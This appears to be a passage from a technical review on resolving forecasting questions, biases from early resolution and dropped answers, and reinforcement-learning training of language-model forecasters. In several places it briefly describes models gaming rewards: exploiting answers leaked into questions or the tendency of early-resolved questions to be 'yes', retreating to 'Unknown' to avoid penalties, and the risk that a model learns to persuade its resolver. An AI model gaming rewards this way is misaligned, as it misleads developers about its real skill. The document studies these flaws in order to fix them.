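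Han and colleagues acknowledge that discarding questions with missing answers loses some that could have been answered a few days later, and for a separate daily benchmark they wait one more day. Delayed and canceled events probably also differ from those that happen on time, so the remaining questions may not be representative. The researchers measured how often answers were missing but did not report how often the retrieved ones were wrong.

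### Newer tests of AI resolvers

Dai and colleagues used a single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with access to a news archive to resolve the smaller questions that models wrote for CruxBench. They checked about 160 of its resolutions by hand and found that the "yes" or "no" was right in 96.9% of them, and both the answer and its date were right in 92.6%. The date matters because it determines which market prices the study compares.

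Unlike the Gemini agents, this resolver readily declared questions unresolvable, doing so for 192 of 2,344 (8%). The researchers examined 50 of these. In half of them, the data did not exist in enough detail or the resolver could not access it. In 18%, the event or the data release fell outside the allowed dates. The other 32% concerned things that are hard to observe, such as whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* within a certain period. Unless the resolver finds two such covers, it has to check every issue from that period to answer the question.

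Dai and colleagues gave unresolvable questions a score of zero instead of dropping them, because a model could otherwise raise its average by writing vague questions. A developer who scores advisers needs a similar rule for claims that cannot be graded.

Older systems did worse on questions from betting markets. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares the 89.3% accuracy that Chainlink Labs measured for GPT-4o with 98.2% for the answers that people propose to UMA. If the survey counts a proposal as correct whenever it matches the final resolution, the human figure would count any wrong answers that nobody challenged as correct.

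| Resolver | Resolutions checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Dai and colleagues) | about 160 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 (Bosse and colleagues) | 100 | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o (Chainlink Labs) | 1,660 | 10.7% |
| Three models voting (Kota) | 1,189 | 16.6% |

Better models are only one possible reason for the lower error rates in the top two rows. Models wrote those questions under instructions to make them resolvable, and the agents could keep searching, whereas Kota's models could use at most ten sources. The samples in the top two rows are also too small to establish which has the lower error rate.

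Errors also occur on questions whose answers are easy to look up. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) used 61 questions from FutureX-Past, a public set of resolved forecasting questions, and corrected the recorded answers to two of them. One gave the wrong winner of the 2026 Japanese Grand Prix, and the other misstated how the winner of Portugal's presidential election had won.

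Newer systems give the agent less freedom in writing questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, which bases many of its questions on scheduled releases from companies, central banks and statistics offices. A template turns each release into a question, and a fixed rule computes the threshold from earlier figures. For example, one question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. A second agent checks the questions that agents write, and the system drops any whose outcome it can't establish.

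FABench can write questions about a past date after the outcomes are known, so nobody has to wait for results. OpenForesight, a training set described later, also draws its questions from past events. Knowing the outcome can influence how a question is written. The fixed rule prevents this for thresholds, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of FABench's first 287 questions were written with the outcomes visible and that building the set took some manual work. Automation can also lower the quality of questions, and Metaculus accepts some of that loss in exchange for speed in *MiniBench*, its series of two-week tournaments for forecasting bots.

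### From three months to ten years

The questions in FutureSearch's test resolved within three months, those in CruxBench within 30 days, and those in FutureWorld the next day. Some of what these tests found should still apply to advice about the next decade. Agents can write clear criteria and check that a source exists, and a resolver in 2036 will probably be far better than Gemini 3 Pro at reading databases and archives. A developer who stores the question and the forecast can choose the resolver then. The question's wording is harder to fix later, because any change after the forecast alters what the adviser was predicting.

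The low annulment rate is less likely to hold for ten-year questions. The resolvability verifier checked whether the source would almost certainly exist at the end of 2025, which is much easier to judge than whether it will exist in 2036. The shutdown made one question in 100 unresolvable in less than three months. If each question had an independent 1% chance of losing its source every quarter, about a third would lose it within ten years. One case is too little evidence to establish that rate, and some sources would return or have substitutes, but a ten-year question needs a fallback more than a three-month one does.

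A resolver that answers "no" when it finds no evidence of an event may also make more errors over a longer period. Only 29% of FutureSearch's questions resolved "yes", partly because many asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and such institutions are slow. More of those plans will go ahead within ten years. A resolver that misses one in ten events that happen, and makes no other mistakes, will be wrong on about 3% of questions if 29% of the events happen and on 6% if 60% do. Large events may become easier to check as more records of them accumulate, but web pages about small events tend to disappear.

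A bigger gap is that nobody tested whether the questions preserved the meaning of a long-range claim. The 500 company seeds resembled long-range business advice because they explained forecasts of revenue in 2030 and 2035, but the agents used them as inspiration for questions about the last weeks of 2025. Bosse and colleagues measured whether these questions were clear and resolvable, but not whether their answers were evidence about revenue in 2035. Given the warehouse reply, the same pipeline might produce a question about whether waiting times at Rotterdam will pass a threshold, set so that either answer is plausible, by March. That question could pass every verifier and still give the owner almost no help in judging a ten-year lease.

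Dai and colleagues offer some evidence on how loosely smaller questions track the main ones. Among their resolved questions, the smaller event happened in 32.4% of cases where the main event happened and in 29.5% of cases where it did not. The difference, 3.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), is not distinguishable from zero. For the three strongest models it was 11 to 12 points, though none of those results was statistically significant on its own. The measure understates the connection because it counts every "yes" as a sign that the main event will happen. If the main question is about a treaty, for example, a "yes" on whether peace talks will collapse points the other way, so that smaller question would lower the measured difference even if it were very informative.

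Bosse and colleagues call conditional questions a promising next step for their system and consider them especially valuable for decisions. They measured error rates for questions about what will happen, but not for questions that compare the results of two choices.

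## Dataset audits and simulations of which questions get an answer

A dataset whose answers are all correct can still mislead a model if the questions that have answers differ from those that don't. FutureSearch largely avoided this problem by giving every question a deadline within three months and waiting until the deadlines had passed. A developer who collects questions about the next decade can use only those that have resolved so far, which are an unrepresentative sample.

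### Events that happen early

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows the problem by simulating 100,000 independent events, each with a deadline and a known chance of happening at any given time. A simulated forecaster states the exact probability that each event will happen by its deadline. Lehmann then checks the forecasts at ten points in time, each time using only the questions that have an answer by then. At the first nine points, events among these questions happen more often than the forecaster said, so perfect forecasts look too low. The gap closes only at the tenth, when every deadline has passed.

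The cause is that a question such as "Will this happen by 2046?" can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline arrives. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has a 64% chance of happening within 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a developer writes 1,000 questions about independent events like this and checks them after two years, about 98 will have resolved, all of them "yes". On those 98, the correct forecast of 64% gets a Brier score of 0.13, while a forecast of 100% gets a perfect 0, so training on them would teach the model to forecast 100%.

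Real datasets contain a milder form of this. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 of the questions had later deadlines, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes", for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. This is about what one would expect, since adding 35 "yes" answers would raise the share by 1.2 points if 30% of the other questions resolved "yes". Metaculus corrects for the effect in its public track record, but a developer who downloads the resolved questions has to correct for it separately.

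The bias is much larger when most questions are long-term. Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an older study for Rethink Priorities, looked at 41 questions about when some development in AI would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters had predicted, which suggests that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Dillon recognized the selection effect and checked all 41. Forecasters had given 11 of the developments at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the study. Their forecasts implied that about six or more of the 11 should have happened, but only four had. The full set therefore weakly suggests that forecasters expected progress too soon, though the sample is tiny and one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have resolved already. Dillon also heard from someone who had written many of Metaculus's AI questions and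 planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. Eighteen months later this hadn't happened, so some answers were missing only because nobody had recorded them.

The bias reverses for things that can fail early but can succeed only at the end. If the question is whether a firm will survive for 20 years, any answer that arrives in the first two years will be "no". This matters for advice because a warning can often be proved right quickly, while reassurance can be proved right only at the end of the period. Suppose one adviser tells the warehouse owner that congestion will pass some threshold by 2036, and another says it won't. By 2028 the first adviser may have been proved right, but the second can only have been proved wrong. A developer who trained on the results available in 2028 would therefore reward warnings. The congestion question proposed earlier avoids this bias because it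 compares 2029 with 2026, so it resolves at a fixed time whatever happens.

### Rewards that arrive early

Early resolution can also change what forecasters say. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a person who prefers to be rewarded soon. Let *p* be the total chance of an event, *e* the chance that it happens early, and *r* the extra weight that the forecaster puts on an early reward. Under the Brier score, the forecast that serves this person best is

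(*p* + *er*) / (1 + *er*),

which is above *p* whenever *e* and *r* are positive and *p* is below 1.

They tested this on 202 Metaculus forecasters, using only questions that had to have resolved by the date of the data, which removes the selection effect. When forecasters said 25%, events with a scheduled date happened 23.2% of the time, but events that could happen on any day happened 17.1% of the time. The difference persisted when the researchers compared each forecaster's own predictions and balanced the topics. A habit of overrating sudden events could produce the same pattern, but forecasts tended to be too low on the few questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, as expected if impatience were the cause.

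Impatience makes forecasts too high, and selection makes them look too low, so good calibration on an unfiltered dataset may just mean that the two errors cancel. A training schedule could affect a language model's forecasts in the same way that impatience affects a person's. If a developer retrains every year on all the answers so far, an early "yes" is used in more rounds of training than a late answer. With *p* at 50%, *e* at 20% and early answers counted twice (*r* = 1), the best forecast rises to 58%. Hoga and Lehmann studied only people, so this is an extrapolation from their formula.

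### What a resolved question gives away

A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it can already be graded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and intends to grade the answer on the spot. The answer must be "yes", since in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was "no". Backtesting, which tests a forecaster on past events while hiding what came later, puts models in the same position. In 2021, people could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that sees this question in a backtest run in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because the question already has an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

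Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, in a set that had all resolved by January 2024. In *PROPHET* (2025), the share was at least 10%. These leaks are separate from the better-known one, in which a model has memorized the outcome. Zhang and Stadie try to measure that one in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026). Using a model whose training ended before the event prevents memorization, but the model can still deduce the answer from the fact that the question resolved early.

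If nearly every resolved question with a distant deadline is a "yes", training will teach a model to say "yes" to distant deadlines, even if it has no information about the backtest. A participant in a 2022 contest for AI forecasters pointed out that a system could score very well by leaning toward "yes" on dates long before the listed deadline. *The Autocast Competition* (Autocast, 2022) agreed that this carried some signal and that good models should take it into account, though it was probably not enough for a high score on its own. Following that advice would help a model in the contest but make it overconfident about the long-range questions on which people most want advice.

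Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that three or ten percent may not change which model ranks first, although some systems may exploit the shortcut more than others. The share is likely to be higher in a dataset built to train long-range advisers, since more of its questions would have distant deadlines. Some recent datasets are still built by collecting questions as they resolve. *WorldReasoner* (2026), for example, has 345 questions that its builders opened while events were uncertain and collected as they resolved, mostly between December 2025 and February 2026. If the builders also opened questions with later deadlines, only those that resolved early would be in the dataset.

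### Questions written from news

A developer who needs more questions than forecasting platforms provide can have a model write them from old news articles, which already contain the answers. This is fast and cheap, but news is mostly about things that happened. A newspaper will report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but will seldom report that schools in Washington are open as usual.

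Paleka and colleagues examined the dataset from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025), which consists of questions generated from daily news. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, and anyone asked should have said "almost certainly not", but the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions are this specific, though they call the judgment subjective.

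To see how much the wording alone gave away, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer the questions without any articles. The test questions came later than the training questions, and too late for the model to have known the answers. The main text reports accuracy above 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. The appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Either figure is very high for a model with almost no ability to forecast. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%. Rebuilding the four-option dataset with a newer model and improved prompts reduced the problem, but DeBERTa still scored 55%.

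Reporters also neglect things that have ended. If a company closes in early 2025, they stop writing about it, so a question writer who works from articles will never ask what its revenue was that autumn. It would have been a reasonable question for a forecaster in 2024, and the right answer was zero. A model trained without such questions would see too few failures, which is a serious gap if it advises people on leases and investments.

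The proportion of "yes" answers therefore depends on where the questions come from. It was 15% in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which used resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, and 29% among FutureSearch's questions, which were written before the events. Bosse and colleagues found that models already lean toward "yes" on such questions, with forecasts averaging between 37% and 42%. Training on news-generated questions could increase that lean.

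One partial fix is to alter each question slightly so that the answer flips, which balances the dataset but leaves the questions just as oddly specific. Another is to avoid yes-or-no questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) builds its OpenForesight dataset from questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. A model can't get these right by saying "yes", but the question may still reveal that something happened. For example, a forecaster asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025 can infer that someone would be.

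Many leaks were much cruder than that. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer itself, even though the prompt told the question writer to avoid this. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of those, and a text search removed the rest. Without this step, training on 30,000 questions made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 questions that had passed every filter did better than 30,000 that had passed only the leak filter.

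### Filters and the questions they remove

Chandak and colleagues began with 744,963 candidate questions and kept 52,183, or 7%. One filter cut the set from 150,500 to 62,279 by removing questions with the wrong type of answer, mainly numbers. Numbers are harder to grade by matching text, but the same rule would remove the question about what a comparable warehouse will cost to rent, along with most of what a business wants to know. For their test set, they also dropped the 15% of questions that another model couldn't answer with a search engine. This removes flawed questions, but also sound ones about events that left little trace online.

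These filters mostly change the subjects that a dataset covers. A filter that depends on how events turned out can do more harm, because it changes how often forecasts at a given probability come true. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 13,920 Polymarket events for its evaluation set and ended with 230. One of its rules, meant to avoid trivial questions, removes events if the market had already priced the actual outcome as nearly certain. The rule doesn't remove events if the market had priced the wrong outcome as nearly certain. Suppose 100 events are priced at 97% and the prices are perfectly calibrated. The rule removes the 97 events that happened and leaves the three that didn't, so all the remaining 97% forecasts are for events that didn't happen.

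Another of their rules requires the price to have moved by a certain amount. By the published formula, an event whose price moved by less than 50 percentage points in total stays only if the net movement was toward the outcome that occurred. The forecasting agents don't see prices, so they can't infer the answer from the trend, though news coverage might reflect it. The two rules together removed 45 of the 423 evaluation events that had reached that stage, so the distortion is probably modest. Ye and colleagues could have removed trivial events without this distortion by dropping every market priced above 95% or below 5%, whether or not the market was right.

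*Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a study of selection in ranking systems, explains why this works. A calibrated forecaster stays calibrated on whatever passes a filter if the filter uses only information the forecaster has already taken into account. If the filter uses anything more, even perfect forecasts can look biased on what passes. The most obvious example of extra information is the outcome, but a resolver's doubts also count because they arise from evidence that appears after the forecast.

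### Dropping the unclear cases

Many developers drop a question when the resolver isn't sure of the answer. Future-as-Label, a training method described in the next section, does this. Like annulment, dropping questions is safe only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely to go missing, even though a missing answer can't be a wrong one.

Let *p* be the true probability of an event, *d*₁ the share of "yes" outcomes that the developer drops, and *d*₀ the share of "no" outcomes. Out of all questions, *p*(1 − *d*₁) remain as "yes" and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*₀) remain as "no". A proper scoring rule rewards the model for matching the frequency among the questions that remain, so it learns

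*p*(1 − *d*₁) / [*p*(1 − *d*₁) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*₀)].

Of 1,000 questions on events with a 30% chance, about 300 will have "yes" outcomes and 700 will have "no" outcomes. If 40% of the "yes" outcomes are too unclear to count and every "no" is clear, 180 "yes" and 700 "no" outcomes remain. A model trained on these learns to predict 180/880, or about 20%, even though every answer it trained on was correct.

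| True chance | Learned if 40% of "yes" outcomes are dropped | Learned if 40% of "no" outcomes are dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 30% | 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | 84% | 94% |

Missing answers multiply the true odds of an event by (1 − *d*₁)/(1 − *d*₀), where *d*₁ is the share of questions that go missing when the event happens and *d*₀ is the share that go missing when it doesn't. If both shares are 40%, the learned probability is correct and the dataset is just smaller. If the shares differ from each other but are each constant across questions, the model still ranks events in the right order, so a test that checks only the ranking won't reveal the error. When the shares vary by subject, the ranking suffers too.

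Early resolution is an extreme case of the same formula. After two years, none of the 20-year questions has resolved "no", so *d*₀ is 1 and the learned probability is 100% whatever *p* is.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found the same pattern in simulations of medical prediction, where some patients never get the diagnosis needed to check the model's prediction. When these labels were missing at random, or for reasons unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the patient's recorded characteristics, a perfectly calibrated model still looked calibrated. When the outcome affected which labels were missing, the same model appeared to overstate risk in one simulation and understate it in another.

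Which answers go missing depends on the resolver and the kind of event. The resolver that Dai and colleagues used for CruxBench was instructed to prefer precision over recall, rely only on explicit evidence, and call a question unresolvable if the event or data was not reported. News reports seldom state that a minor event did not occur, so a resolver that follows these rules strictly will tend to lose "no" outcomes, and the model will learn probabilities that are too high. "Yes" outcomes are more likely to go missing when the event itself destroys the evidence, as when congestion drives the owner's cargo to Antwerp. FutureSearch's Gemini agents answered "no" when they found nothing, which replaced missing answers with possibly wrong ones, a problem studied in separate experiments.

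### Keeping only questions that had to resolve

The simplest remedy for early resolution is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by now. Lehmann recommends this, as do Paleka and colleagues. In practice, the developer goes by the deadline in each question's original text, not the date it resolved, and drops any question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it already has an answer.

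On Metaculus, this filter removed 35 of Lehmann's 2,018 questions. For long-range advice it can remove every question, because no 20-year question written today would qualify before 2046. The filter therefore yields a clean dataset of short-term questions, and skill at those may not carry over to long-term ones. It also doesn't address questions that came due but never got an answer, such as the overdue ones on Dillon's list, so the developer has to check for those as well.

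### Asking for a probability by each year

An adviser can give the probability that the event happens by the end of each year, instead of one probability for the whole period. For the event with a 5% yearly chance, the correct forecasts are 5% by the end of the first year, 9.75% by the second and 14.3% by the third, rising to 64% by the twentieth. After two years the developer can score the first two forecasts on all 1,000 questions, including the roughly 900 for which nothing has happened.

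If the forecast is a full curve *G*(*t*), the probability that the event happens by time *t*, the developer can add up the Brier penalties to date:

∫₀ᶜ [*G*(*t*) − *o*(*t*)]² d*t*,

where *c* is today and *o*(*t*) is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before. This is a shortened form of the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for forecasts of quantities and dates. Since each point on the curve has its own proper score and *c* doesn't depend on the outcome, the best report is still the true curve.

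Lehmann calls collecting forecasts over time the superior approach and illustrates the point with a case where this wasn't done. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. Counting only the earthquakes that have happened makes the forecasts look too low, and a full evaluation has to wait until 2038. The alternative is to assume that the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes 3.8% over the first 11, which can be compared with the record for all areas, whether or not they had a large earthquake. This assumption is tolerable for earthquakes but would be a poor one for port congestion, which builds up with trade and falls when a new terminal opens.

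Hoga and Lehmann also consider fixed dates the best option for most purposes. They looked at three alternatives. Raising later rewards to offset impatience requires knowing how impatient each forecaster is. Removing rewards takes away the reason to be careful. Correcting the forecasts afterwards requires knowing how far each one was distorted.

Tests of short-range forecasting already ask about several dates. In a test drawn from the benchmark ForecastBench, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) got 591 scored outcomes from 200 questions by asking about 7, 30 and 90 days ahead. Those outcomes aren't independent, since one event can settle a question for all three dates, so they provide less evidence than 591 separate questions would. For long forecasts, the larger problem is that only the early dates get scored. The owner could ask her adviser about congestion in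 2027 and 2028 as well as 2029, and learn by early 2028 whether the 2027 forecast was accurate. She would still know little about how accurate the adviser's forecasts are for the last years of a ten-year lease.

### Writing the questions first

Writing questions before anyone knows the outcome, and then following up every one, deals with most of the bias from news and with the deduction that a question must already have an answer. FutureSearch's agents used news articles as seeds, so their questions still lean toward subjects in the news, but a planned law reported in an article may or may not pass.

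This method is slow. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) calls it the gold standard but notes that years may pass before anyone can check the forecasts. Backtesting on past questions is faster, but the questions have to resolve after a model's training data ends, so the newest models have the fewest usable questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that the usable period is shrinking as developers train on more recent data and release models more often. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't help. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tried this with nine models on 477 questions, and the models with better reasoning were worse at answering as if they didn't know. In *Hindcast* (2026), Ye, Dineen and colleagues instead let models read only old Reddit posts and replay markets that have since resolved. This controls what the model reads, but the developer still has to choose markets by their original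 deadlines.

### Estimating what is missing

None of these methods recovers an answer that the resolver couldn't find, but the developer can calculate how far the missing answers could shift the share of "yes" answers. Suppose 30% of the answered questions are "yes". If 8% of all questions have no answer, as in CruxBench, the true share is between 28% (if all the missing answers are "no") and 36% (if all are "yes"). If 36% have no answer, as in FutureWorld, the range is 19% to 55%.

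To narrow the range, a person can investigate a random sample of the dropped questions and estimate *d*₁ and *d*₀. The developer can then give each remaining "yes" a weight of 1/(1 − *d*₁) and each "no" a weight of 1/(1 − *d*₀), which cancels the bias on average. In the example with 180 "yes" and 700 "no" answers, each "yes" would count 1.67 times, and the learned probability would return to 30%. Weighting also recovered the true calibration in the medical simulations. It fails when one of the rates is 1, because no answers of that type are left to weight.

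Weights are useful even when the questions were selected deliberately. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests models on simulated worlds in which the true probabilities can be estimated, and picks equal numbers of questions from each band of probability. Most candidate questions had probabilities near the ends of the range, so this selection overrepresents the middle and improves the score of a forecaster who always says 50%. Weighting each question by the number of candidates it represented made that forecaster's score worse, although it still beat all 24 models. Consistent bias accounted for 29% of the models' excess error before weighting and 21% after.

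Checking the dropped questions by hand is slow. FutureSearch's expert needed 13 minutes for an ordinary question, and at that rate 100 questions would take about 22 hours. The dropped questions may take longer, because a resolver has already failed to settle them. A person will fail to settle some of them too, and for those the developer will have only a range.

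## Training experiments that reward models for resolved outcomes

A developer who has questions with reliable answers can score a model's forecasts on them and use the scores in training. Since 2025 several groups have done this, mostly with questions that resolve within days or weeks. Their models became better calibrated, and some matched much larger ones. But small details of the reward, such as the score for a missing answer, strongly affected what the models learned.

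### From a resolved question to a change in the model

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. The developer picks a forecast date before the event and hides everything published later. The event also has to come after the model's original training data, or the model might remember the outcome.
2. The model reads the question and any permitted news, reasons in writing and states a probability. It does this several times, usually four or eight, and chance variation in its reasoning produces different forecasts.
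3. A resolver that can see later news records what happened, and a program scores each forecast.
4. Training makes the responses with better scores more likely and the others less likely.

The usual method for the last step is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced for math problems. GRPO calculates each forecast's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the forecast's score. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the whole response if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

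Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the model's four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the 90% forecast gets the largest advantage, so this one outcome pushes the model toward overconfidence. If the event doesn't happen, the 90% forecast gets a much larger push in the other direction. Over many such events, the 70% forecast does best:

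| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

(The next subsection explains the last column.)

Learning from resolved outcomes is slow because any single outcome can mislead. It also reinforces faulty reasoning that happened to produce a good forecast. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding a single outcome may teach a model to write reasoning that justifies the outcome instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand. Some developers reward the reasoning as well, as in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), which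 a later section discusses.

### Why standard GRPO makes forecasts extreme

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, that standard deviation is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so the division magnifies the advantages from a "yes" about three times as much as those from a "no". As a result, the model learns as if the event had an 87% chance, and the 90% forecast comes out best.

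Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version of this result for large groups. If outcome *k* has probability *q*ₖ, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the model's scores when *k* happens, the division pushes the model toward probabilities proportional to

*q*ₖ / σₖ.

These forecasts match the true probabilities only if the scores are equally spread out for every outcome. In the researchers' runs, the distortion made forecasts too extreme, but it can also flatten them or shift probability between options.

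In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, using the negative Brier score as the reward. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the trained model's forecasts fell in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For a question on whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's output described this as extremely unlikely and then gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth. Many Polymarket questions have a nearly certain answer, so a high share of extreme forecasts isn't always a fault, but a forecast of zero is wrong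 for an event that is unlikely but possible.

With the division removed, some responses switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke down into fragments. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations, and a limit on length. With these changes and about 100,000 more questions generated by a program, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and gibberish was rarer, though some remained. They trained the model on the questions in date order and used each only once, because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes.

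ReMax, an alternative to GRPO that compares each forecast's score with a learned baseline, produced the best result. Combining seven forecasts from the ReMax model gave a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time that was probably far larger. GRPO without the division did almost as well, at 0.192. Polymarket's prices scored much better than all of them, at 0.151.

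Ye and colleagues later tested this directly by training the same model with and without the division. The division made both the Brier score and the log score worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Future-as-Label

Some of the same researchers then automated the whole process in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). They generated yes-or-no questions about future events using only news articles published by a chosen date. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and decided whether each event had happened. Training never changed this resolver, and it had no access to the forecasts, so the forecaster could not learn to persuade it.

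The researchers discarded any question that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence. They don't report how many they discarded or which way those events turned out, so the size of any resulting bias is unknown. They argue that the resolver's mistakes add noise but don't give the model anything to exploit. Even if that's right, one-sided mistakes would still bias the forecasts.

The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons of days to several weeks. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, made four forecasts per question, and the reward was the log score. The researchers limited every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which capped the penalty for a single forecast at 6.9.

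On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, all with later forecast dates, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. On 500 generated questions like those in the training set, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198.

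The starting point was very poor, since answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Part of the gain may also have come from learning how rarely the events in such questions happen. If 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who said 23% every time would score 0.177 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Turtel and colleagues don't report that baseline. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that outcome-only rewards may encourage models to fall back on base rates.

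Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 generated questions. On the test's scale, always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" answers in an earlier tournament, earned 22.3. The model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. It was clearly doing more than repeating a base rate, although a better sense of base rates could explain some of the seven-point gain. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added only three points. Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded.

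All these experiments used past events, but FutureWorld, the daily question system described earlier, trains models on events as they unfold. It stores each day's forecasts and the searches and reasoning behind them, adds the rewards the next evening and then updates the model. Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days, and the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

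### OpenForesight and free-form answers

Bad reasoning has a good chance of being rewarded on a yes-or-no question, because a guess is often right. Chandak and colleagues reduced this problem by training mostly on OpenForesight, whose questions have short free-form answers. The filters described earlier removed 93% of the generated questions. The first filter made the biggest cut, with a checking model rejecting 60% of the questions, most often because the source article didn't clearly support the answer.

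As the last section described, training on questions that leaked their answers made the model worse. *Curating the Future*, the conference version of the paper, also reports that training directly on the uncurated questions lowered performance. Generating questions automatically is cheap (the training set cost about $2,200 to build), but most of the questions are unusable.

The model gives its best answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. A small language model checks whether the answer means the same as the recorded one, and the score is

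1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong.

This is the Brier score for a question with many possible answers, assuming the model gives every other answer a probability of zero. The researchers added a constant so that an answer with zero confidence always scores 0. If an answer given with confidence *q* has a chance *p* of being right, the expected score is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*².

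The rule rewards honest confidence but gives a model little reason to attempt a hard question. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, and answering "Unknown" with no confidence earns 0. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained with this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When they added one point for every correct answer, that rate dropped to about 4%. With the extra point, a 5% guess earns 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the best policy is still to state the true probability.

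The combined reward also produced the most accurate answers. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model overconfident, and it scored below zero on the Brier rule, worse than a model that always gives zero confidence.

On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the final 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b and gave more correct answers than Qwen3-235B, though some other large models were more accurate. Training on free-form questions alone didn't improve performance on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, so the researchers added 2,000 of those to the final training set.

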